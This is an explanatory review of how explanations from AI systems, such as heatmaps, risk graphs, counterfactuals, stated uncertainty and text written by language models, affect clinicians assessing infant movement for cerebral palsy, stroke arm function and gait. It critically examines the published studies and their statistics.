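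Networks for images combine each pixel with its neighbours on a grid. A skeleton has no grid, so these are *graph networks*, which combine each body point with the points connected to it. The wrist is connected to the elbow, and also to itself in the frames just before and after. Nguyen-Thai and colleagues give the basic step within one frame, which in words is:

new values for a point = σ(learned weights × scaled sum of the old values of the point and its neighbours)

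The scaling adjusts for how many neighbours each point has, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. After one step, the wrist's values contain information about the elbow, and after two they also contain information about the shoulder. By the last layer, the values at one body point may reflect the movement of much of the body, which makes a heatmap that colours that point harder to interpret.

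An automatic search chose ten network designs, and the team trained each one seven times on different parts of the data, giving 70 networks. The risk for a window is the median of the 70 networks' predictions, and the risk for the baby is the median of the risks for all its windows.

| Method | Cerebral palsy cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 graph networks | 15 of 21 | 7 of 118 | 71.4% | 94.1% |
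| GMA observers | 14 of 20 | 13 of 115 | 70.0% | 88.7% |
| Earlier model with hand-picked features | 15 of 21 | 32 of 118 | 71.4% | 72.9% |

Groos and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three methods had about the same sensitivity. The networks were clearly more accurate overall than the earlier model, but their advantage over the GMA observers could be due to chance. The networks identified 12 of the 13 children with cerebral palsy on both sides of the body, but only 3 of the 7 with it on one side.

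The software also reports how much the networks agree. It shows green if fewer than a quarter of them predict cerebral palsy and red if more than three-quarters do. Like the agreement between SenseToKnow's 1,000 runs, their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Two of the 21 children with cerebral palsy got a green result.

Groos and colleagues did not investigate whether the networks use fidgety movements, other known signs such as kicking, or patterns that nobody has identified.

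### How a network produces a heatmap

*Class activation mapping* (CAM) uses the last part of the network. Just before the final score, the network has a set of feature maps. Each map holds one number per body point, which indicates how strongly some learned pattern is present there. The network averages each map over all the points, and the score is a weighted sum of these averages:

score = sum over maps of (weight of the map × average of the map over all points)

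The result is the same if one first computes the weighted sum at each point and then averages over the points. CAM uses these weighted sums as attributions:

CAM value of a point = sum over maps of (weight of the map × value of the map at that point)

Here is an invented network with three body points and two feature maps:

| | Head | Wrist | Ankle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
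| Map 2 (weight −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAM value | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which is also the average of the three CAM values. The software would colour the ankle red.

CAM works only if the network ends with an average and a weighted sum. *Gradient-weighted class activation mapping* (Grad-CAM) drops this requirement. It replaces each map's weight with the average gradient, which is how much the score changes for a small change in the map at one point, averaged over the points:

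Grad-CAM value of a point = sum over maps of (average gradient of the map × value of the map at that point)

In the example, raising map 1 by 0.3 at the ankle raises the map's average by 0.1 and the score by 0.2, so the gradient is 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 2/3. For map 2, the gradient is −1/3. The Grad-CAM values for head, wrist and ankle are then −1/3, 1/3 and 1. These are the CAM values divided by three, so both methods rank the points in the same order. In networks whose final layers are structured differently, the rankings can differ.

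The CAM values in the example account for the score exactly, but they explain only the last step of the calculation. They don't show which movement produced the 2 in map 1, or whether it came from the ankle, because the earlier layers have mixed each point with its neighbours.

The real system takes the median attribution for each point across the 70 networks. The ankle's value may come from one network, the wrist's from another and the risk score from a third, so the attributions no longer add up to the score. The researchers therefore had to test whether the attributions are still a good guide.

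### Moving the points to test the heatmap

If a heatmap is faithful, moving the points it ranks highly should change the prediction a lot, and moving the others should change it little. Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, measured both on the Norwegian system:

- PGI (prediction gap on important features) = average size of the change in predicted risk after disturbing the *k* highest-ranked points
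- PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) = average size of the change after disturbing all the other points

A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. To disturb a point, the researchers shifted it in a random direction by 1 per cent of the baby's height (about six millimetres for a baby 60 centimetres long), by the same amount in every frame. They did this 50 times for each window and each value of *k* from 1 to 19. For comparison, they also ranked the points by random attributions.

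They measured stability by how much the attributions changed relative to how much the input changed, and took the largest ratio:

instability = largest value of (relative change in attributions ÷ relative change in input)

Zero is ideal. There is a separate version for each kind of input (positions, velocities and segment lengths), and others compare the change in the attributions with the change in the network's output or its internal values. The results for the 70 networks together were:

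| Measure | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 | Higher |
| PGU | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 | Lower |
| Instability relative to positions | 39.3 | 39.2 | 145.8 | Lower |

Both methods did better than random on all three, and Pellano and colleagues conclude that they can provide reliable and stable explanations.

However, the differences in faithfulness are small. PGI is the area under a curve that runs from *k* = 1 to *k* = 19, so a PGI of 0.782 doesn't mean that the risk changed by 78 percentage points. If the curve advances in steps of one point, dividing by 18 gives the average change, which is about 4.3 percentage points of risk for CAM and 4.4 for Grad-CAM, compared with 3.9 for random attributions. The heatmaps were better at identifying points that don't matter. Moving those points changed the risk by an average of about 2.9 percentage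 points for CAM and 2.7 for Grad-CAM, compared with 3.9 for random attributions.

Pellano and colleagues report that the advantage over random on PGI was statistically significant (p < 0.005). Their p-values for comparing CAM with Grad-CAM are consistent with a test in which each window counted 19 times, once for each value of *k*. Those 19 results are closely related, since the nine highest-ranked points are also among the ten highest-ranked. If the comparison with random used the same kind of test, it overstates the amount of independent evidence.

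The results also varied between the ten network designs. In one, both methods did worse than random on PGI (0.680 for CAM and 0.621 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.762 for random). In another, CAM did slightly worse than random on both PGI and PGU. With ten designs, some of this could be chance, but a developer who used a single network instead of 70 couldn't assume that its heatmaps were faithful.

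Random attributions are easy to beat on stability because they change with every draw. A program that always coloured the left leg red, regardless of how the infant moved, would get a perfect stability score of zero.

The researchers shifted each point by the same amount in every frame. A wrist that is six millimetres further left throughout still moves at the same speed, so the test changes the baby's posture and proportions but hardly its movement. The velocity version of the instability measure divides by the change in velocity, which is close to zero here, and this probably explains why its values run into the millions. Pellano and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for studying velocity because it did better than CAM on this version, but that seems to be weak support.

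### Correct predictions only

The researchers tested explanations only for infants whom the system had classified correctly. They drew 24 windows from 15 infants with cerebral palsy and 136 from 111 infants without it. They left out the six missed cases and the seven false alarms, so the results don't show whether heatmaps are faithful when the system is wrong, which is when a clinician most needs a good explanation. A heatmap in those cases could be faithful and reveal the mistake, or it could look as reasonable as the others.

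Pellano and colleagues say that the stability measure requires a correct prediction, but their formula requires the prediction to stay the same after the disturbance, which a wrong prediction can also do. The faithfulness measures have no such condition. Thirteen infants would still be a small sample, but researchers now have larger collections of videos. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, for example, used data from 1,053 infants to predict the result of the GMA.

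An earlier experiment, reported in *From Movements to Metrics* (Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen, 2024), gives further reason for caution. The researchers applied CAM and Grad-CAM to a graph network that recognises everyday actions from 3D skeletons. For "writing", the action the network recognised least well, random attributions had a better PGI than either method unless the researchers moved the points by 80 centimetres. They concluded that the faithfulness measure was unreliable for this network because its predictions barely changed even after large disturbances.

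That may be right, since no ranking can do well if no point makes much difference. Or the heatmaps may have failed to find the points that mattered. *Opening the Black Box*, the summary of a doctoral thesis that combines these studies, reports only that both methods performed worse than random on this network. The methods did better on the cerebral palsy system by the same measure, and it would be inconsistent to trust the measure only there.

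### What the model responds to

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show what was wrong with the movement of the body part it colours. Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, investigated what the model responds to by changing the movement itself. They took 493 windows that the system rated very low risk and 493 that it rated very high risk. They then slowed down or sped up parts of the body, so that a limb passed through the same positions at a different pace. The results for the points that CAM had ranked as important, and for the rest of the body, were:

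| Windows | Points changed | Change | Median risk before | Median risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Arms and right leg (important) | Slower | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Low risk | Rest of the body | Slower | 0.02 | about 0.05 |
| High risk | Head (important) | Slower or faster | 0.89 | hardly changed |
| High risk | Rest of the body | Faster | 0.89 | 0.36 to 0.15 |

Slow limb movement raised the predicted risk and fast movement lowered it. Changing the range of angles through which the limbs moved had less effect, although widening it in the high-risk windows lowered the risk to about 0.50.

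In the low-risk windows, CAM highlighted the points that mattered most. In the high-risk windows, it highlighted the head, but changing the head's speed made almost no difference to the prediction, while speeding up the rest of the body often reversed it. Grad-CAM had much the same problem in the high-risk windows, where it highlighted the head, neck and shoulders.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the heatmaps. The rest of the body has many more points than the head, and the fastest versions went well beyond normal infant movement. The researchers also chose the important points by how often each was red across the training windows, so they did not test each window's own heatmap. They suggest that their changes may not have captured what matters about head movement, or that the model is biased towards the limbs. Another possible explanation is that the graph network passes information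 between connected points, so the values it stores at the head may partly describe the arms.

Parents who saw a heatmap with their baby's head in red would probably ask what was wrong with the way the baby held its head, although the experiment suggests that they should ask about the arms and legs instead.

The finding about speed is more useful to a clinician than the heatmap because speed is easy to understand. If slow limbs raise the score, a clinician can be more sceptical of a high score for a drowsy baby. But a model that relies heavily on speed may be using different evidence from the observers, even though it is about as accurate as they are. According to *Mobile Solutions for Clinical Surveillance and Evaluation in Infancy*, the early research behind the GMA found that the movements of preterm and term infants differed in quality, not quantity.

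### Colouring limbs by what they lack

The colours in an earlier system have a clearer meaning. McCay, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable Abnormal Infant Movements Identification*, divide the body into five parts: each arm, each leg, and the head and trunk together. For every 100 frames, a classifier decides whether each part shows fidgety movements. The software averages these decisions over the video to give each part a score between 0 and 1. A second classifier uses the five scores to judge whether the baby's movements are normal or abnormal. If the first classifier finds no fidgety movements in a body part, the software colours that part red.

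A red arm therefore indicates no fidgety movements in that arm, which a trained observer can check by watching it. The final decision also uses these scores, so the picture reflects how the model decides more closely than BU-NKU's decision tree reflected its forest. However, McCay and colleagues gave every body part the label of the whole video, so the classifier learned from arms labelled "abnormal" even when only the legs were abnormal.

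The researchers report 100 per cent accuracy, but the percentages in their comparison with other methods imply that they tested only 12 videos, four of them abnormal. Twelve correct results out of 12 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 74 per cent. They judged the pictures by looking at them and did not report a test with other assessors.

Nguyen-Thai and colleagues built the highlighting into the network. Their model learns *attention weights*, which determine how much each joint and each short clip counts when the network combines them. The model achieved an AUC of 0.82 on a dataset of 235 videos. The weights are part of the calculation, but like a heatmap, they show where the network found evidence, not what kind of movement occurred there.

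Colouring single points may also be a poor way to show some of the evidence. *The 5000 Babies Project* predicted cerebral palsy from hand-made features and found that measures relating one joint to another were among the most useful, while measures of single joints were less effective. If the important sign is that both legs always move together, a heatmap can colour both legs but can't show that the problem is their timing.

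### A risk graph in the clinic

The Trondheim team eventually gave clinicians a different kind of explanation. Sporsem and colleagues followed the developers for 18 months as the developers tried the system with three clinicians and nine infants. The developers had expected to need methods such as Grad-CAM, but they first showed the clinicians only the risk score, to see what they would ask. The second infant's score was 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen.

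The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk. The graph is faithful in one respect, because it shows the numbers that the system combines into the final score. However, it doesn't explain why the predicted risk was high in a particular window, so clinicians have to work that out themselves.

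The third infant shows how easily that can go wrong. The score was 8 per cent, and Hanne wondered why it wasn't 0 or 1. She and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds, where the graph was higher, and noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," she said. But the tracker that Groos and colleagues describe tracks no points beyond the wrists and ankles, so the model could not have detected the clenched fist.

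The last 30 seconds probably also had little effect on the 8 per cent figure. If the system still took the median of the windows' risks, a few high values would hardly have changed the result. For example, five windows with risks of 5, 6, 8, 10 and 90 per cent have a median of 8 per cent, and it would still be 8 if the 90 were 10.

Sporsem and colleagues warn of this kind of "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians project their own reasoning onto the system. Still, the graph got them to look again. The system put the eighth infant's risk at 76 per cent, but the clinicians thought it was low, so Hanne rewatched the video and carried out a detailed scoring, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely. The study doesn't report whether the child turned out to have it.

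The study had only three clinicians and nine infants, so it can't show whether the graph improves decisions. It also didn't compare the graph with heatmaps, which the clinicians might have found useful too. Two of the study's four authors were also informants, and one of them, Lars Adde, may benefit financially if the system reaches the market. In June 2026, Adde, Finserås and colleagues presented a user interface for the system at a conference on childhood disability (*Towards early automated detection of cerebral palsy*), describing its explanations as "on clinician's own terms".

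## Scoring stroke rehabilitation exercises: what explanations do for therapists

The Trondheim developers watched three clinicians use a risk graph but did not compare it with anything else. Researchers in stroke rehabilitation have compared different explanations in small experiments. They showed therapists videos of patients' arm exercises with a computer's scores, varied how the scores were explained, and recorded how the therapists scored the patients.

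### How therapists score an arm

A stroke often leaves one arm weak or clumsy. Therapists can use the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) to measure how well the arm works. The patient sits at a table and performs 19 tasks. In 16 of them, the patient grasps and moves an object, such as a marble, a wooden block or a drinking cup. The other three are larger arm movements. The therapist scores each task from 0 (the patient can do no part of it) to 3 (normal), so the total ranges from 0 to 57.

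A patient who can't straighten her elbow may still reach a cup by leaning forward. Therapists call this compensation. It needs different treatment from a real recovery of control, but both can earn the same score. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026) also reports that two trained therapists who scored the same recordings gave different scores for 124 of 904 tasks (13.7 per cent).

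Scoring is difficult partly because therapists can't see everything at once. Ahmed, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Acquisition Through Participatory Design for Automated Rehabilitation Assessment* that therapists usually watch the start of a movement from the side of the affected arm, then switch to the other side to see the fingers. When two clinicians could review recordings from several angles, the estimated uncertainty about the score was about two-thirds lower than for one therapist scoring in the standard way.

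Therapists also have to decide what is normal for each patient. In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020), nine therapists said they look at the unaffected arm first and judge the affected one against it because, as one put it, "there is no exact single normality for assessment".

In the 2026 data, therapists agreed less about particular deficits in the movement (Cohen's kappa between 0.27 and 0.67) than about whole tasks (0.75). Two therapists may both give a movement a 2 but disagree about what was wrong with it. This is a problem for anyone designing explanations, because an explanation would normally name those deficits.

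An explanation could affect a therapist in four ways, which studies often fail to distinguish. She may like the explanation, trust the system's scores more, understand the system better, or score patients more accurately. Someone can like and trust a system more while making worse decisions with it. A questionnaire can measure liking and trust, but measuring understanding and decisions requires a test with right and wrong answers. To test understanding, a study could ask therapists to predict the system's score for a new video.

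### Showing therapists the features

Lee and colleagues recorded 15 stroke patients doing three exercises with each arm: raising a cup to the mouth, reaching for a light switch and moving a cane forward. A Kinect, a camera that also measures depth, tracked their joints. Software turned the tracks into named features, such as the angle of the elbow or the speed of the wrist. A neural network trained on one therapist's scores then rated range of motion, smoothness and compensation, each from 0 to 2. Its scores matched the therapist's with an average F1 of 0.83 out of 1.

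The system chose different features for different patients, since one patient may compensate by twisting the trunk and another by leaning back. A second network picked the features one at a time, and at each step it could either add another feature or give a score. The penalty was 0.01 points for each feature and 1 point for a wrong score, so another feature was worth adding only if it lowered the chance of a mistake by more than about one percentage point.

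Therapists saw up to three of these features on a chart that compared the affected arm with the other one, along with still images and graphs of the joints' paths. Two therapists had helped rename the features, so that "normalized trajectory distance of spine x" became "leaning trunk to the side". Comparing the arms suits the way therapists work, but the researchers added the comparison for display, and the network had learned from patients' affected arms and from healthy people. So a large difference between the arms may justify a low score even though it didn't cause the network to give that score.

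Seven other therapists each scored 45 videos, 15 with each of three versions of the screen:

| Screen | Agreement between therapists (F1) | Trust (1 to 7) | Time per assessment | Time spent on the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 0.66 | 4.6 | 79 s | 79 s |
| Video and predicted scores | 0.69 | 3.8 | 98 s | 82 s |
| Video, predicted scores and explanation | 0.71 | 4.7 | 95 s | 47 s |

The therapists found the full version more useful than the one that showed only scores, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant. Agreement rose significantly between the first version and the last, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to the explanation. However, the predicted scores alone account for more than half of that rise. Only the last step, from 0.69 to 0.71, isolates the effect of the explanation, and the researchers report no test of it.

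Agreement among the therapists also does not show that they scored patients more accurately. If all seven had copied the computer's scores, they would have agreed perfectly even when the computer was wrong.

With the explanation, the therapists spent 47 seconds on the video instead of 82. This may be efficient, and several were glad not to have to search the video for evidence. But anything the features leave out is visible only in the video. One therapist reported starting to rely more on the analysis and replay the video less. The same therapist noticed that the compensation score was wrong for a patient who leaned sideways, and that the features shown did not include sideways lean. That gap would have been hard to spot in a heatmap that showed the trunk in red.

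Such comments can improve the system even if they don't improve the decision at hand. In follow-up work by Lee, Siewiorek and Smailagic, tuning the system with therapists' feedback raised its average F1 score from 0.84 to 0.91.

### What would have to change for a different score

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, the fall-risk formula would not have flagged the patient if their step-width variation had been 1.2 instead of 1.5. For a neural network, software has to search for such a case by changing feature values and keeping those that are close to the original but produce a different output.

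In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) thought that counterfactual explanations would make people more critical, because a list of important features encourages people to look for confirmation, whereas a counterfactual makes them consider how the score could have been different. They recruited seven therapists, with almost 13 years' experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched patients raise a cup to the mouth and judged range of motion or compensation.

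Each person made eight decisions with highlighted features chosen by SHAP, and eight with the same kind of features plus counterfactuals described in words. They gave their own score first, then saw the computer's score and the explanation, and could change their score. In each set of eight, the researchers deliberately included five wrong outputs and three right ones.

The headline result is that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21 per cent. That figure is really the increase in correct decisions, 29 out of 136, and it includes decisions where the computer was right. The published counts allow a more informative breakdown:

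| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 11 more, of 35 | 28 more, of 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 6 more, of 21 | 4 more, of 30 |
| Correct decisions overall | 5 more, of 56 | 24 more, of 80 |

The therapists rejected 31 percentage points more of the wrong outputs, but also 29 points more of the right ones. They seem to have become more sceptical in general, with little improvement in telling good outputs from bad. General scepticism helps when five outputs in eight are wrong. If therapists reacted the same way to a system that was right 80 per cent of the time, then in every 100 decisions they would avoid about 6 mistakes and make about 23 new ones. The laypeople were more discriminating, and with the same system they would avoid about 11 mistakes and make about 11 new ones.

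These counts may also exaggerate the explanations' effect, because they cover final decisions, including those where people had disagreed with the computer before seeing its output. The drop in people's scores after they saw a wrong output is a better guide. On a scale of 100, the therapists' F1 fell by 8.6 points with highlighted features and 2.8 with counterfactuals. For laypeople, it fell by 18.0 and 14.0. Counterfactuals therefore reduced the drop by 5.8 points for therapists and 4.0 for laypeople, far less than the counts suggest. Although F1 is not a share of decisions, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the two sets of videos, or people's first impressions of them, already differed.

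People preferred the version with only highlighted features, even though they accepted more wrong scores when using it. They gave it a trust score of 73.8 out of 100, compared with 45.2 for the version with counterfactuals. They also rated it as more useful and less frustrating, and took 57 seconds per decision instead of 75. A hospital that chose between the versions by questionnaire would have picked it. Lee and Chew regard the lower trust in the counterfactual version as healthier, since the computer was right only 37.5 per cent of the time.

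The experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the network. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) did test understanding, although its 236 participants were estimating house prices. Some saw no explanation, some saw which features mattered, and others saw counterfactuals, either as single values or as ranges. Only those who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than people with no explanation. When participants later had to predict the AI's output for a new house, none of the explanations gave a significant advantage. The ranges helped people use the AI's output, but they apparently learned little about how the system worked.

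### xAARA: phases, deficits and a stated uncertainty

Ahmed and Rikakis, at the University of Southern California, have been building software that scores the ARAT itself. *Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2025) describes an early version that only distinguished scores of 2 from scores of 3. It was right for 89.0 per cent of validation clips, where guessing would get half. But there were only about 100 validation clips, and the random split apparently allowed the same patient to appear in both training and validation, as in the ChaLearn contest. Five clinicians were due to review 500 of the software's ratings on a dashboard and fill in a questionnaire, but this study was still ongoing when the paper was written, and the paper includes no questionnaire results.

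The 2026 version, xAARA, uses all four scores and keeps each patient's videos together when it splits the data. One camera films from the side of the affected arm, one from above, and one from the opposite side with a close view of the hand. Software tracks the body, the hand and the object, and divides the task into up to four phases: the start of the reach, the grasp, the transport and the release. 692 models estimate how likely each score or deficit is, and the system combines their estimates. The clinician gets a score for the task, a score for each phase, a list of probable deficits in movement quality, and a measure of how uncertain the result is. If the result is too uncertain, or its parts contradict each other, the system refers the case to a clinician.

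On 788 exercises by 88 patients, xAARA matched the clinicians' agreed score for 94.2 per cent of tasks and 81.3 per cent of phases. Therapists already think in terms of phases and deficits, so this output should be much easier to use than a heatmap. But the explanation is less reliable than the task score. An exercise had 3.4 scored phases on average, so if the errors were independent, about half of all exercises would contain at least one wrong phase. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. Unlike PainChek's items, the phase scores also don't add up to the overall score. Largely separate models produce the phase and task scores, and the system then checks whether they are compatible.

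The stated uncertainty is the most distinctive part, and it depends on how the system combines its models. Essentially, the system multiplies their probabilities, leaving out models that rate the possible scores as almost equally likely. Suppose three models each give a 70 per cent chance to a score of 2 and 30 per cent to a 3. Multiplying gives 0.343 and 0.027, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 93 per cent for the 2. That increase is correct if the three models' errors are independent. But if all three misjudged the grasp because the patient's thumb was hidden, they are in effect one model, and the probability should have stayed at 70 per cent.

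Ahmed and Rikakis measure uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread over all four scores). The average fell from 0.599 for a single model trained on ordinary scores to 0.023 for the full system. They present this 96.1 per cent reduction as a main result and call the uncertainty calibrated.

The system's reported average uncertainty of 0.023 is too low for it to be well calibrated if it is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated system with that error rate would have the lowest average uncertainty if it were certain about most exercises and evenly split between two scores on the rest. It would be wrong on half of the split exercises, so these would have to make up 11.6 per cent of the total. An even split between two of the four scores counts as an uncertainty of 0.5, which gives an average of 0.058. The reported figure is less than half of that, so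 the system is overconfident, as one would expect from multiplying related models.

This means clinicians will receive some wrong scores with a reassuring label and no request for review. The study doesn't report what share of the wrong scores the system referred, so the number that would be missed is unknown. Referring uncertain cases still seems right in principle, but its value depends on that share.

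Ahmed and Rikakis also examined the 124 tasks on which the two therapists had disagreed. The system's score always matched one therapist's score. This is weaker evidence of the system's accuracy if most of the disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, because a program that always answered "2" would then also match one therapist almost every time.

Four clinicians who had not helped to develop xAARA each reviewed 100 of its assessments after an hour's introduction. They agreed with every score of 0 or 1, 98.8 per cent of the 2s, and only 67.0 per cent of the 3s. All four said they would be willing to adopt the system. But they were judging scores the system had already supplied, which may have influenced them. They didn't score the same videos without it, so the study can't show whether it changed or improved their decisions. Any time saving is also doubtful, because a review took 2.5 minutes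 per task, compared with 2.7 minutes for the therapists who had scored the recordings from scratch.

### Whether stated uncertainty is enough

Some researchers would give clinicians this kind of information instead of conventional explanations. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need to know how reliable a particular recommendation is. A therapist with ten minutes per patient might well prefer a prompt to check a particular score to a chart of three features.

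However, even accurate confidence figures don't prevent overreliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 written cases to diagnose with a simulated AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy. After each case, the doctors learned the right answer and reported how much they trusted the AI. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

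The researchers then varied the explanation according to the user's trust. Doctors and laypeople with low trust saw reasons for the AI's answer, and those with high trust saw reasons against it. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. The same explanation could thus help or mislead a therapist, depending on how much the therapist trusts the AI at the time. Putting this into practice would be hard, because the researchers asked people about their trust after every case and could not estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

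### Biased advice about chest X-rays

The largest experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model used chest X-rays, not video of behaviour. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's advice either alone or with an image-based explanation. Each clinician saw three cases with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

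Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The advice changed this by the following number of percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but even at the top of that interval, the clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

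The explanations contained usable clues that the AI was biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they openly marked irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who know that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia were still misled. A misleading heatmap of a moving arm would probably be harder to catch, because nearly every part of the arm could plausibly matter.

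### Newer experiments with clinicians

More recent studies of medical images mostly find that the benefit comes from the AI's prediction and that the explanation adds little. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

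The effect of explanations can vary widely between people, which an average can hide. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with predictions, then with explanations as well. They measured trust, reliance and performance separately. Adding explanations raised confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further, and some sonographers' estimates got worse.

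In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with several kinds of help, including explanations written by a language model (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). The written explanations made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones.

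The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study with more favourable results, in which clinicians given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Studies differ in how accurate the AI was and what the explanations looked like, so these findings don't necessarily conflict. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

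The skin-lesion experiment also found that people relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own view, which suggests asking clinicians to commit to an answer first. A scoring screen for stroke exercises could easily include this step. But Lee and Chew's participants gave their own answers first with both kinds of explanation, and wrong AI outputs still made their scores worse.

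## Gait assessment with written explanations from language models

In the skin-lesion experiment, explanations from a language model made people more confident even when the AI was wrong. Developers of systems that assess walking are now adding the same kind of explanation because clinicians already expect text. As *MotionDecipher* (2026) points out, clinical gait analysis typically ends in a report describing how the joints moved.

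Explanations that only highlight parts of a video take more work to interpret than written ones. In *Explainable Gait Abnormality Detection Using Dual-Dataset CNN-LSTM Models*, Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM heatmaps to show which parts of a walker's silhouette influenced a network, and SHAP to show which frames did. If a heatmap marks the left arm in red, a physiotherapist still has to work out what was wrong with its movement, whereas they can check a written explanation such as "The left arm barely swings" directly against the video.

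### From a walk to a diagnosis and a text

*BioGait-VLM* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns a video of someone walking to one of eight classes and writes a rationale. The classes include normal walking, Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn discs and bones in the neck press on the spinal cord.

The researchers built the system on InternVL3.5, a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. Such models work on tokens. A token is usually a short piece of text, which the model represents as a list of numbers, but another network can convert images into lists of the same kind. BioGait-VLM has three streams of input:

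- Video: InternVL's image network converts each of 32 frames into a list of numbers.
- Timing: a small additional network summarises how these lists change during the walk, to capture its rhythm.
- Skeleton: separate software estimates 46 numbers describing the pose in each frame, such as joint angles. A template writes them out as text, for example as degrees of knee bend, and the language model receives this text as tokens.

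Chen and colleagues left InternVL unchanged and trained only the timing network and a final classifier. The classifier makes the diagnosis from a weighted sum of numbers from the language model and the timing network. The language model writes the text separately, and the classifier doesn't use it, so the diagnosis would be the same without the text.

The skeleton text is limited to 1,024 tokens, or 32 per frame. A labelled angle takes several tokens, so the language model gets either a few angles from each frame or only the first part of the walk. It is also unclear how the skeleton could affect the diagnosis. In models of this kind, the computation at each token normally depends only on that token and earlier ones. According to the paper, the skeleton tokens come after the video tokens, and the classifier uses only what the language model computes at the video tokens. If so, the skeleton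 can affect the generated text but not the diagnosis. The software may differ from this description, since the results changed when the researchers removed the skeleton tokens.

### Accuracy on unseen people

The researchers combined 942 clips of 198 people from a public collection of gait videos with 239 recordings of 30 patients with myelopathy, whom they filmed at Washington University. They kept each person's clips together, which the ChaLearn organisers had not done, and tested the system on 266 clips of 46 people who did not appear in the training data. In the results below, F1 runs from 0 to 100, and the average gives all eight classes equal weight:

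| Version | Accuracy | Average F1 | F1, normal | F1, Parkinson's | F1, myelopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1% | 52.9 | 31.8 | 66.7 | 98.1 |
| Without skeleton tokens | 64.3% | 43.8 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 98.1 |
| Without timing network | 63.8% | 42.4 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 93.3 |
| Without either | 60.0% | 44.2 | 21.1 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| TSN, an ordinary video network | 37.1% | 35.9 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |

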